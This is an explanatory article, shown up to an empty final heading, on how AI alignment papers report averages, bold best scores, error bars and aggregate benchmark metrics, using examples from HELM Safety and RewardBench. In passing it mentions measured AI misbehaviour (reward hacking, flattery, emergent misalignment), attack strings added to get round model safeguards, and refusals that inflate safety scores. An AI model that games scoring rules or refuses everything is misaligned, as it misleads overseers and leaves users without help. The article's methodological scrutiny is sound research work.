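# How Alignment Papers Report Averages, Best Scores and Uncertainty

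## What do the averages and bold numbers in an alignment paper mean?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend, which includes being useful, declining dangerous requests and telling the truth. Most experimental papers in the field present their results in a table, with competing methods or models in the rows and tests in the columns. The last column is often an average, and the highest number appears in bold.

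The meaning of the rows depends on the experiment. Researchers who study training train one language model in two or more ways and compare the results. Those who study defences add a protection to a model, such as a filter that screens incoming requests, and count how many attacks still get through. Behavioural experiments measure how often models do a particular thing, such as flattering the user or gaming a scoring rule, and their rows are often models rather than methods.

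### From one response to one number

Every table entry is built from items, each of which is one test prompt, question or scenario. The model writes a response to each item, and a judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, scores the response, say 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some researchers collect several responses to each item and average the scores into an item mean. The average over all the items in a test set is the dataset score, which is normally the most detailed result that a paper reports.

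Further averages come on top. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, tested a method called TrinityX on three dimensions, that is, three qualities that they scored separately. The model GPT-4o judged helpfulness on 805 instructions. A small moderation model sorted responses to 3,021 unsafe prompts into safe and unsafe. For honesty, a third judge marked answers as truthful or not and as informative or not, and the authors multiplied the two shares. They then built an aggregate score, one number that combines several others:

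average = (helpfulness + honesty − share of unsafe responses) / 3

The minus sign makes sense because unsafe responses are bad, but it means the average runs from −33.3 for the worst possible system to 66.7 for a perfect one, rather than from 0 to 100. One baseline in the paper's table scores −3.13. The highest average is 48.91, and a reader who takes that for a percentage will think the system got about half of everything wrong.

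*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares mixing training data with merging the weights of separately trained models as ways to make one model helpful, honest and harmless. Each resulting model is scored on eleven datasets. Eight are averaged for helpfulness, two are averaged for harmlessness, and one measures honesty. The paper's "Norm Gain" is the average of the percentage changes from the starting model on these three dimensions. The paper's own method improved helpfulness by 1.41%, honesty by 8.79% and harmlessness by 34.72%, for a Norm Gain of 14.97%. This figure can't be converted back into a share of good responses. The helpfulness average also mixes different scales. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, and the starting model's 8.25 on it is averaged with scores such as its 93.65% on a science quiz.

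The last level of averaging is the mean over models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is a behavioural experiment on models that already misbehave in a known way. It mainly measures how much their rate of misbehaviour changes after consistency training, which is further training meant to make a model's answers agree with one another. Each cell of its summary table averages about 25 runs, five for each of five models.

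### An invented example

Suppose a paper compares two training methods, A and B, by training one model with each and testing both on the same 700 items. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Method | Harmful requests answered safely (200 items) | Truthfulness questions answered correctly (400 items) | Harmless requests not refused (100 items) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 61.0 | 88.0 | **79.7** |
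| B | 87.0 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 78.2 |

The percentages are easier to interpret as counts. A's model answered 180 harmful requests safely, and B's answered 174. B's model answered 250 truthfulness questions correctly, and A's answered 244. A's model helped with 88 of the harmless requests, and B's helped with 85. The last column is the mean of the three dataset scores, so each dataset has the same weight regardless of its size, and one harmless request affects the mean as much as four truthfulness questions.

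Papers about attacks tend to reverse the first column and report an attack success rate, which is the fraction of adversarial attempts or goals that a judge counts as successful, so lower is better. If the 200 harmful requests were attacks, with one attempt each, and the judge counted every unsafe answer as a success, A's model would have an attack success rate of 10% and B's a rate of 13%. The rate also depends on whether attempts or goals are counted. An attacker who tries for one goal ten times and succeeds once has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. A metric's name doesn't always show whether higher or lower is better. For example, Kashyap and colleagues call their share of unsafe responses a "safety score", so a lower score is safer.

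### Bold type in a real table

Bold usually marks only the highest printed number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry habit of bolding the top result without necessarily checking whether chance could explain its lead. The paper covers language-model tests in general, not alignment in particular.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how authors state the convention. The paper examines which prompts are worth training on in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that gives a model pairs of responses and trains it to favour the preferred one in each pair. For each prompt, Guo, Li and colleagues generated five responses, used a separate scoring model to estimate how strongly one response would beat another, and measured how much those preferences varied from pair to pair. They then trained separate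 models on the half of the prompts with the most variation, the half with the least, and a random half.

The main measure is the win rate, the fraction of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, the judge is GPT-4-Turbo and the opponent is a fixed set of reference responses. A second version, the length-controlled win rate, corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the opponent is an early version of GPT-4. A win rate means little unless the opponent and the prompts are specified. For example, the Llama model trained on the high-variation half of the UltraFeedback dataset had a win rate of 40.9% on AlpacaEval and 32.2% on Arena-Hard.

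The caption of the results table gives the rule: "Bold numbers indicate the best performance within each model-dataset combination." Applied to the Mistral model and UltraFeedback, the rule produces this:

| Training prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variation | **31.2** | **36.1** | **19.6** |
| Random half | 31.0 | **36.1** | 17.7 |
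| Least variation | 30.1 | 35.1 | 18.8 |

The first bold number leads by 0.2 points and the second is a tie. For the same model on another training set, the length-controlled lead is 3.4 points (32.5 against 29.1), and the bolding is the same. According to the caption, the high-variation prompts "consistently" outperform the others, but the main text more accurately describes them as good as or better than the random half.

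Still, Guo and colleagues explain what their bold means, while many tables leave readers to guess. A small table in *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows the paper's own method in bold at 27.8, against 27.4 for a rival, and the caption doesn't explain the bold.

### Three claims in one bold number

A reader who sees A's 79.7 in bold will tend to come away with one of three beliefs, or with all of them at once:

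1. A scored higher here.
2. A would score higher on similar items.
3. A is the better method.

The table shows the first. It does not show the other two.

Even the first claim is only about how one judge scored one set of responses. If the researchers ran both models again on the same 700 items, the responses and the scores would be slightly different.

The second claim is about untested items. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and the pool's average as the quantity of interest. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the company's plain-language account of his paper, describes the worry as "luck of the draw", meaning that one model may have been given questions that happened to suit it. In the invented table, A leads by six harmful requests out of 200, and a different 200 requests might have reversed that lead.

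The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given the two quantities names. Its *New Report*, which introduces the technical publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate an estimand, and these are two different estimands. When NIST analysed results from 22 language models, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a paper could truthfully report that one model does better on this test, but it would have no good evidence that the same model does better on similar tests.

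Sometimes the narrow quantity is enough. For example, a company may have a fixed list of requests that its model must refuse, and need to know only whether the latest update still refuses them. Research papers usually need to support broader conclusions. Guo and colleagues want to advise people on how to choose training prompts, and that advice is useful only if it holds beyond 805 particular instructions.

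The third claim is the strongest, and a bigger test would not be enough to support it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes generalising to more items of the same kind from generalising to the hidden property that the items are supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. Its example is a coding test whose scores barely change between runs. The problems came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that saw that site in training, so the scores, though stable, measure memory. Similarly, A's training data might contain requests phrased like the 200 in the alignment test. A's model would then have learned the phrasing, and would do no better than B's when someone asked for the same thing in other words.

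In the invented table, the row labeled "A" reports the scores of one model that the researchers trained once with method A. Training again with the same method, or starting from a different model, could produce different scores. Which method is better also depends on what a person needs. Someone who cares only about truthful answers would pick B.

### The statistical terms

Whether the second claim holds is largely a statistical question, and a handful of terms covers most of what papers report about it.

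The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores or runs are spread. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, one variant of consistency training lowered the rate of reward hacking (gaming the scoring rule) by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. The spread is larger than the average reduction, and in about a fifth of the runs reward hacking became more common.

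The standard error measures how much an estimate, such as a mean, would typically vary if researchers repeated the sampling. It shrinks as the sample grows, but the standard deviation does not. In Miller's example, a fictional model has a standard error of 0.7 points on a test with 5,000 questions and 3.2 points on a test with 164. Guo and colleagues put their standard errors at 1% to 2% for most of their results, several times the 0.2-point lead in the table above. Papers use "±" for both the standard error and the standard deviation, so readers have to check which one is meant.

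A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated, usually from the standard error, by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. On the 5,000-question test, Miller's first fictional model leads the second by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. On the 164-question test, it trails by 3.1 points, with an interval from 7.2 behind to 1.0 ahead. This second gap is larger but less certain, because its interval includes zero.

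A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If A's lead over B had a p-value of 0.03, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in about 3% of repeated tests. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that A and B are equal, although people often read it that way.

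All of these can describe variation between items or variation between training runs, and a small standard error across items doesn't show that results vary little between runs. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Training again with a different seed gives a second model from the same recipe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour well outside that task. Of the 11 models with results for two seeds, three showed the effect under one seed but not the other, so a paper with a single seed would have reported the effect as present or absent in those three depending on which seed it used.

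The random seed also affects ordinary leaderboard scores. In Cho and colleagues' main table, their method has a length-controlled win rate of 35.7 on Mistral, against 32.1 for SimPO, a rival training method. They then repeated the training for both methods with three more seeds and got 34.51 ± 0.72 against 31.44 ± 1.37. Their method still led, but its score in the main table is more than a point higher than its average over the later runs.

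## How often do alignment papers report uncertainty?

There appears to be no field-wide count of how many alignment papers report a standard error, confidence interval or significance test with their main results. One large count covers language-model benchmarks in general, and reviews of safety benchmarks mention the question without giving a number. The one study that samples alignment papers directly has covered ten so far, and it mostly measured other things.

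Guo et al. and Cho et al. both report some uncertainty, but two papers are too few to show how common this is in alignment research.

### The 16% figure

The large count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The review mainly examined whether these tests are valid measures of things like reasoning or safety, and the use of statistics was one question among many.

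The review began with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (between 2020 and 2024 for three of them). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance, which left 522. Then 29 human reviewers selected 445 and filled in a long questionnaire about each.

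Of the 445 papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That is about 71 papers.

Papers probably didn't need to do much to count toward the 16.0%. The questionnaire had a question about which statistical methods each paper used to aggregate and compare scores, with "mean and variance" among the examples, so a paper that reported a standard deviation over a few runs would seem to qualify even if it never tested whether one model beat another. Elsewhere Bean and colleagues describe the same 16.0% as the share that did any statistical testing, but the figure also includes papers that only gave uncertainty estimates, so the share with actual tests is at most 16.0% and likely lower.

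The reviewers didn't always agree, either. A random 46 of the papers got a second review, and agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 across 30 multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This average doesn't show how well the reviewers agreed on statistics, but with this much disagreement overall, the decimal in "16.0%" looks too precise.

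About 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) were on alignment. The paper gives no separate figure for how many of those reported uncertainty, and the two percentages are compatible with any number from none to all 36. If alignment benchmarks were typical, it would be about six. The data may well contain the answer, because the published codebook has one field for each paper's topic and another for its statistical methods, so someone could filter one by the other.

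Even that figure would cover only papers that introduce a benchmark. A typical preference-training paper proposes a new training method and tests it on existing benchmarks, so the review would exclude it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It stops in 2024, the year Miller published his advice on error bars, so it can't show whether that advice changed anything. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, says that statistical tools for evaluations exist but that "adoption is uneven", which is plausible but isn't a count.

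### Reviews of safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recorded how each one represents the probability and severity of harm. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a binary proportion, such as an attack success rate or a share of harmful responses. They also write that safety benchmarks "typically report point estimates without confidence intervals", meaning that they give a single number with no range around it.

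That sentence doesn't include a percentage, so "typically" could mean 60% or 95%. It is still some evidence, because it is the impression of people who have read many safety benchmarks.

The 79% is also informative because a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes is about the easiest kind of score to put an error bar on. As long as the items are independent, the standard error depends only on the rate and the number of items. In the invented table, method A's 90% on 200 harmful requests has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which any reader could calculate from those two numbers. Technical difficulty is therefore a poor excuse for leaving intervals out of a benchmark of this kind, and readers can calculate some of the missing uncertainty themselves. To work out how much scores vary across repeated training, though, they would need the scores of models that the authors may never have trained.

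*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks. It lists each benchmark's task, release date, number of samples, languages, licence and available code, and a second sheet lists each metric's definition, formula and departures from standard usage. None of the fields Solanke describes records whether a paper gives intervals or standard errors, so anyone counting the papers that do would have to check the papers themselves.

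*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on language-model evaluation and safety from 2018 to 2026, cites the 16% figure from Bean and colleagues when discussing statistical practice in benchmarks. It correctly describes the figure as a finding about 445 benchmark articles. But readers of a safety survey could easily take it for a finding about safety research, even though more than nine in ten of those benchmarks measured something other than alignment.

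### Ten alignment papers

The closest thing to a direct sample is a pilot by Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The paper proposes stricter rules of evidence for the field, arguing that alignment has to rule out rare disasters and can't rely on good averages. To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie preregistered a study plan that calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers, with two people separately coding each paper on five yes-or-no markers.

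Of the ten papers in the pilot, four are about preference training, three about red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures) and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what goes on inside a model), and one about robustness.

| Marker | Papers with it (of 10) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial reporting | 4 | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
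| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0% | 0.0–27.8% |
| Explicit residual risk or uncertainty | 9 | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reporting completeness | 1 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

The fourth row is the one most likely to mislead. It counts papers with a substantive discussion of their limitations that goes beyond boilerplate, which Navaie calls "a deliberately low bar". Authors could meet this standard by explaining at some length that they tested only small models on English prompts, without reporting any error bars. The natural summary, "90% of alignment papers report uncertainty", would therefore be badly wrong.

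The "reporting completeness" marker probably doesn't measure whether papers report uncertainty, though its name suggests it might. The paper's appendix gives scoring rules only for a separate audit, described below, and not for the pilot's five markers. The audit rule with the most similar name covers whether authors report failures and null results alongside successes, and whether they fixed their main outcome in advance. If the pilot's marker means roughly the same, nine of the ten papers fell short on selective reporting, which is a serious problem but a different one from failing to report uncertainty. As far as the paper shows, none of the five markers counts standard errors, confidence intervals or statistical tests.

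In the first row, all three red-teaming papers and the robustness paper reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the four preference-training papers or the two interpretability papers did. This is unsurprising, since red-teaming papers are about adversarial testing, but it means the overall 40% depends on the mix of topics in the pilot. If the same pattern held, the figure would have been 60% in a pilot with six red-teaming papers and four preference-training papers.

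The split between preference-training and red-teaming papers makes sense and may well be real, but seven papers are too few to establish its size. Navaie uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that works even when the proportion is 0% or 100%. Applying the same formula to each group separately gives 0% to 49% for the preference-training papers and 44% to 100% for the red-teaming papers.

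Navaie puts the most weight on the third row, and argues that even the upper end of its interval, 27.8%, shows that independent verification "cannot be common", however much under-counting one allows for. The interval doesn't support the claim about under-counting, because it accounts for chance in which ten papers were sampled but assumes that each was coded correctly. If the coder missed a single independent check, the count becomes one in ten and the upper end of the interval rises to 40.4%, as the second row of the table shows. Navaie was the only coder, so there is no way to estimate how often such misses happen, and the pilot is meant to support Navaie's own proposal. Navaie is open about most of this, calls the figures indicative and says that nobody should read them as claims about the whole field.

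### Eight well-known papers

The separate audit applies Navaie's proposed rules to eight influential papers published between 2017 and 2023. Four are on preference training (including the InstructGPT and Constitutional AI papers), two are on red-teaming and safety evaluation, one is on interpretability and one is on robustness. Each paper gets a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partly met) or 2 (met) on each of eight principles.

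All eight papers scored 0 on "uncertainty accounting". A score of 2 requires a structured list of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the system could fail, a statement of the remaining risk and of what would prove the authors wrong, and calibration or sensitivity analyses where these apply. A looser discussion of uncertainty earns a 1. The scoring rule doesn't include ordinary error bars, so a paper with a confidence interval in every table cell could still get a 0.

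Oddly, nine out of ten papers pass in the pilot, but none of the eight in the audit gets even partial credit. Navaie's explanation is that alignment researchers admit limitations in prose but rarely produce the structured documents the audit checks for. This explains why no paper scored 2, but doesn't fully explain why none scored 1, since a substantive discussion in prose would seem to be enough for that. Part of the reason may be that the audit covers different papers, or that the coding rules require the lower score when the coder is in doubt.

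Navaie selected the eight papers as illustrations and did most of the scoring. A second person gave 24 scores across three of the papers, and 83% of them matched Navaie's. The paper fairly describes the exercise as a check that people can apply the rules at all. Its summary of the results isn't fully reliable, because the text says that independent verification scored near zero in every group, while the table gives 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for preference training and 1 for each of the other two groups.

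In July 2026 Navaie described the full study as in progress, and no follow-up had been found by early October. The full study will be better than anything available now, but its sample of 30 papers is still small. If half of them showed some practice, the confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%, and the figures for each research area would be based on perhaps seven or eight papers. Unless the markers change, the study also won't count error bars.

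Navaie writes that mainstream machine-learning papers "routinely report confidence intervals or *p* values" and that the real gap is in deeper kinds of uncertainty, such as whether a result holds in a different setting. But the 16.0% figure suggests that papers introducing language-model benchmarks often lack confidence intervals and *p* values too.

### What conferences ask for

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) searched the text of all 194 papers from ICLR 2017. The phrase "confidence interval" appeared in 11 papers (6%), and 11 mentioned hypothesis testing, with terms such as "p-value" or "t-test", although 174 had a section heading containing the word "experiment". This kind of search includes papers that only mention a confidence interval and misses those that write "standard error" or "±". Neither count is about alignment, and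 the difference between 6% in 2017 and 16% in the later review doesn't show progress, because the two counts cover different papers and measure different things.

NeurIPS, one of the six conferences in the review by Bean and colleagues, now has authors attach a checklist to every submission. According to Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, the only statistics question in the 2021 version was whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds after running an experiment several times. In 2023, NeurIPS expanded the question to include other information about statistical significance. Recht criticizes this expansion as "statistics creep", but calls the original question "not the worst question in the world", since it's useful to know whether a result is stable or changes wildly from run to run.

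A more recent version appears at the end of Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, which is not an alignment paper. Item 7 asks whether error bars are "suitably and correctly defined", or whether the paper gives other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they provide error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. The guidelines then ask them to:

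- state what source of variation the error bars capture, such as the random start of training or the split between training and test data;
- explain how they calculated the error bars and what they assumed;
- make clear whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that run into impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

This list is reasonable, and a paper that followed it would avoid most of the confusion over "±". But authors can choose which source of variation to report. In the invented example, they could answer "yes" with intervals that cover only the choice of items, not variation between training runs.

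According to *paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions, authors may also answer "no" to the item on error bars if they give a justification, for example that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". Unlike that item, the one on reproducibility warns that reviewers won't look kindly on a "no" for an experimental paper.

Cost is a fair reason for not reporting some kinds of uncertainty. Training a large model five times costs about five times as much as training it once, and many academic groups can't afford it. Bean and colleagues make the same allowance in their recommendations. But cost doesn't justify leaving out variation between test items, because researchers already have the score for every item and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. A "no" on grounds of cost should therefore mean only that the researchers did not repeat the training, and a paper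 can say so and still report standard errors over its test items.

There is no known count of how many authors, in alignment or elsewhere, could back up a "yes" on the checklist with what is in their papers. Without one, the share of "yes" answers would measure what authors say about their papers, and it may be higher than the share of papers that report uncertainty properly. Authors are under some pressure to be accurate, because the instructions say that reviewers see the checklist and use it as one factor in their judgment. Kim and colleagues answer "yes" and explain in two sentences that they use 95% intervals based on 10,000 random resamplings of their data, and call a difference significant when its interval excludes zero. Readers can check this against their results.

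The checklist also applies only to papers submitted to NeurIPS. Preprints don't require one, and they are the largest known publication category in Solanke's catalogue, with 46 benchmarks.

### Where there are no counts at all

The only figures found for preference training and interpretability are Navaie's, which cover eight preference training papers and three interpretability papers, even with the pilot and the audit combined. There seem to be no figures for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

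System cards, the documents in which companies describe the tests and risks of a new model, may be the most important gap in the evidence. Companies use them to explain why a model is safe enough to release, so a missing uncertainty interval there could have larger consequences than one in a workshop paper. We found no count of the statistical practices in 2026 system cards. The closest evidence is Navaie's audit, which gives OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report a 0 for uncertainty accounting, under a rule that doesn't cover error bars.

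Ulurmak and Kurban do use system cards, but for a different purpose and separately from the 373 studies in their main survey. They observe that organisations differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and the way they report results. They consider a system card good evidence of what a company says it did, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Anthropic has publicised Miller's advice, and a reader could check whether its 2026 system cards consistently follow it by going through them and keeping a tally. The same check could be done for every other developer.

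## What can an average across datasets and dimensions hide?

An aggregate score can have a sound confidence interval that doesn't account for the choice of datasets, the weight given to each one, or the method used to put their scores on a common scale. Other reasonable choices might have given a different system the best score.

### Weight per item or per dataset

Suppose systems A and B take two tests of different sizes. These numbers are invented.

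| System | Large dataset (1,000 items) | Small dataset (100 items) | Mean of the two datasets | Mean of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | **80.0** | 88.2 |
| B | 92 | 60 | 76.0 | **89.1** |

B got 980 of the 1,100 items right and A got 970, so B leads if every item counts equally. The dataset mean weights the two tests equally, so one item in the small test counts as much as ten in the large one, and A leads by four points. A leads whenever the small test has more than a sixth of the weight.

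Both averages are correct, but they estimate different quantities. The item mean estimates how often a system succeeds on an item drawn at random from the combined pool. The dataset mean is the right figure for someone who thinks the two kinds of request are equally common or equally important. A dataset's size is rarely a good guide to how common or important its kind of request is, because it mostly reflects how easily researchers could produce the items.

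HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, shows how extreme the differences in size can be. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combine five test sets:

- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes.
- AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful replies.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only sound unsafe.
- HarmBench has 321 requests for harmful help.
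- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blatantly dangerous prompts.

The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. For the other four, two judge models rate the responses, and the score is the mean of their ratings. All five scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, and the aggregate is their plain mean:

HELM Safety = (BBQ + AnthropicRedTeam + XSTest + HarmBench + SimpleSafetyTests) / 5

If every listed item counted equally, BBQ would have 59% of the weight, and the three smallest sets would have less than 1% combined. BBQ is so large because its creators filled in templates, so few people would want that weighting. Weighting each dataset equally is a reasonable fix, but it makes some items count far more than others. Version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard uses 995 red-team items (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Anthropic Red Team*) and 100 from SimpleSafetyTests (Stanford AIMS Lab, *SimpleSafetyTests*),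 so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt has about ten times the weight of one red-team prompt, as in the invented example.

### Two reward-model benchmarks

A reward model scores each response, and preference training uses those scores as a target. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses, one verified as better than the other. The model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher.

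The final score mixes several kinds of weighting. Within the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety sections, every prompt counts equally. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code each count for half, although there are 447 mathematics prompts and 984 code prompts. The Prior Sets section contains four older preference datasets, and each of those counts equally. The sections are then combined like this:

RewardBench = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

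Lambert and colleagues halve the weight of the Prior Sets because they consider these datasets noisy and lacking clearly defined tasks. This judgment is defensible. Weighting all prompts equally would give the Prior Sets about 85% of the total weight, and a single summarisation dataset about 45%. *M-RewardBench* (2024), which covers 23 languages, also weights by prompt count within sections and then averages the sections.

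The successor benchmark is simpler. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, take the unweighted mean of six domains:

RewardBench 2 = (Factuality + Precise Instruction Following + Math + Safety + Focus + Ties) / 6

For five of the domains, the score is accuracy at picking the one correct response out of four. The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one with whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

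The domains range from 102 prompts to 495, so it's possible to reweight the published results by prompt count. For two of the models this changes the order:

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
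| Ties | 102 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| Published mean of domains | | **79.5** | 78.4 |
| Mean weighted by prompts | 1,865 | 80.4 | **84.4** |

Weighting by prompt count turns Gemini's one-point lead into a four-point deficit. Leaving out Ties, because its score isn't an accuracy, also puts the Skywork model ahead, by 79.5 to 79.2. The prompt-weighted mean isn't better than the published one, since the counts partly reflect how many prompts survived filtering, but the published average doesn't establish that Gemini is the better reward model. Gemini is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants help with mathematics. The top model in the table, another Skywork model, stays on top under both weightings.

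### Scale, direction and chance

Averaging scores across datasets assumes that a point on one is equivalent to a point on another. This assumption fails for Yang and colleagues' helpfulness average because it combines scores on different scales. A perfect MT-Bench score would raise the average by only about 0.2 points.

Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scores can still be spread very differently. The figures below come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which lists the HELM Safety scores of six models as of November 2025. The middle column is calculated from the rounded figures in that source.

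| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | **0.98** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench has a fifth of the weight in the average but determines almost the whole ranking, because the models differ by up to 0.58 on HarmBench and by less than 0.04 on the mean of the other four sets. The average also makes the differences look small. Grok-4 averages 0.84, although it scored 0.40 on one of the five tests.

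A common remedy is to rescale the scores so that every dataset has the same standard deviation across models. That would give the other four sets more influence, but on sets where nearly every model scores above 0.9, it would mostly magnify tiny differences. The result would also depend on which models are in the table, because adding or removing a model changes the standard deviation.

A mix of scores where higher is better and scores where lower is better is easier to handle. HELM Safety scores every dataset so that higher means safer before averaging, whereas Kashyap and colleagues subtract the share of unsafe responses. Either method works if the paper explains it.

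Readers also need to know what score random guessing would get. It gives 50% on RewardBench and 25% on the five accuracy domains of RewardBench 2, so a model that can answer half the items correctly and guesses on the rest would score 75% on the old test and 62.5% on the new one. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Its items are harder, but some of the drop could come from the lower chance level.

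A program can also do well on some safety tests by refusing everything. If it answered every prompt with "I can't help with that", it should get nearly full marks on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam, and so a HELM Safety average of about 0.6 even if it scored zero on the other two tests. Scores such as 0.84 look less impressive against 0.6 than against zero. A reward model that always rated refusals higher would get about 66% on RewardBench's Safety section, because a refusal is the better response in 490 of the 740 items.

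### Which cases are included

In the main RewardBench table, the reward model Prometheus-8x7B has no score for the Prior Sets, so its 75.3 is an average of four sections. It ranks just above a version of Nous-Hermes-2, whose 74.8 is an average of five. On the four sections where both models have scores, Nous-Hermes-2 leads by 77.2 to 75.3. Prometheus ranks higher because its average leaves out the Prior Sets, where Nous-Hermes-2 scored lowest.

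Dropping a category for every model can also change the order. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on a different safety test, whose categories come from company policies and regulations:

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.81 | **0.98** |
| Content safety risks | **0.88** | 0.83 |
| Societal risks | **0.97** | 0.95 |
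| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | **0.93** |

GPT-5's lead comes entirely from the first category. Without that category, Claude would lead by 0.93 to 0.91. A school choosing a chatbot might care most about content safety, where the model with the higher average has the lower score. The two safety leaderboards also give some models very different scores. Grok-4 averages 0.84 on HELM Safety and 0.40 on this test, so a claim that a model "scores well on safety" means little unless it names the test.

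A dataset can also come in easier and harder versions. Kaiyom and colleagues ran some models on HarmBench twice, once with plain requests and once with a machine-generated string added to each request to get around the model's safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower with the added strings (0.625 to 0.765). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends the requests directly, while the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them. The leaderboard score therefore mainly measures how models respond to plain requests.

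An average can leave out cases that the judge failed to grade. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of one model's HarmBench responses, it graded only 72.8% of them and often refused when the response was harmful. Averaging only the graded responses would probably have given too high a safety score, so they chose judges that failed less often.

The choice of tasks can change which model has the highest average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a paper from outside alignment, averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first at least once. The models were mostly variants of similar designs, so close scores may partly explain why the top model changed, but many alignment tables also compare variants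 of one model.

### Other ways to combine scores

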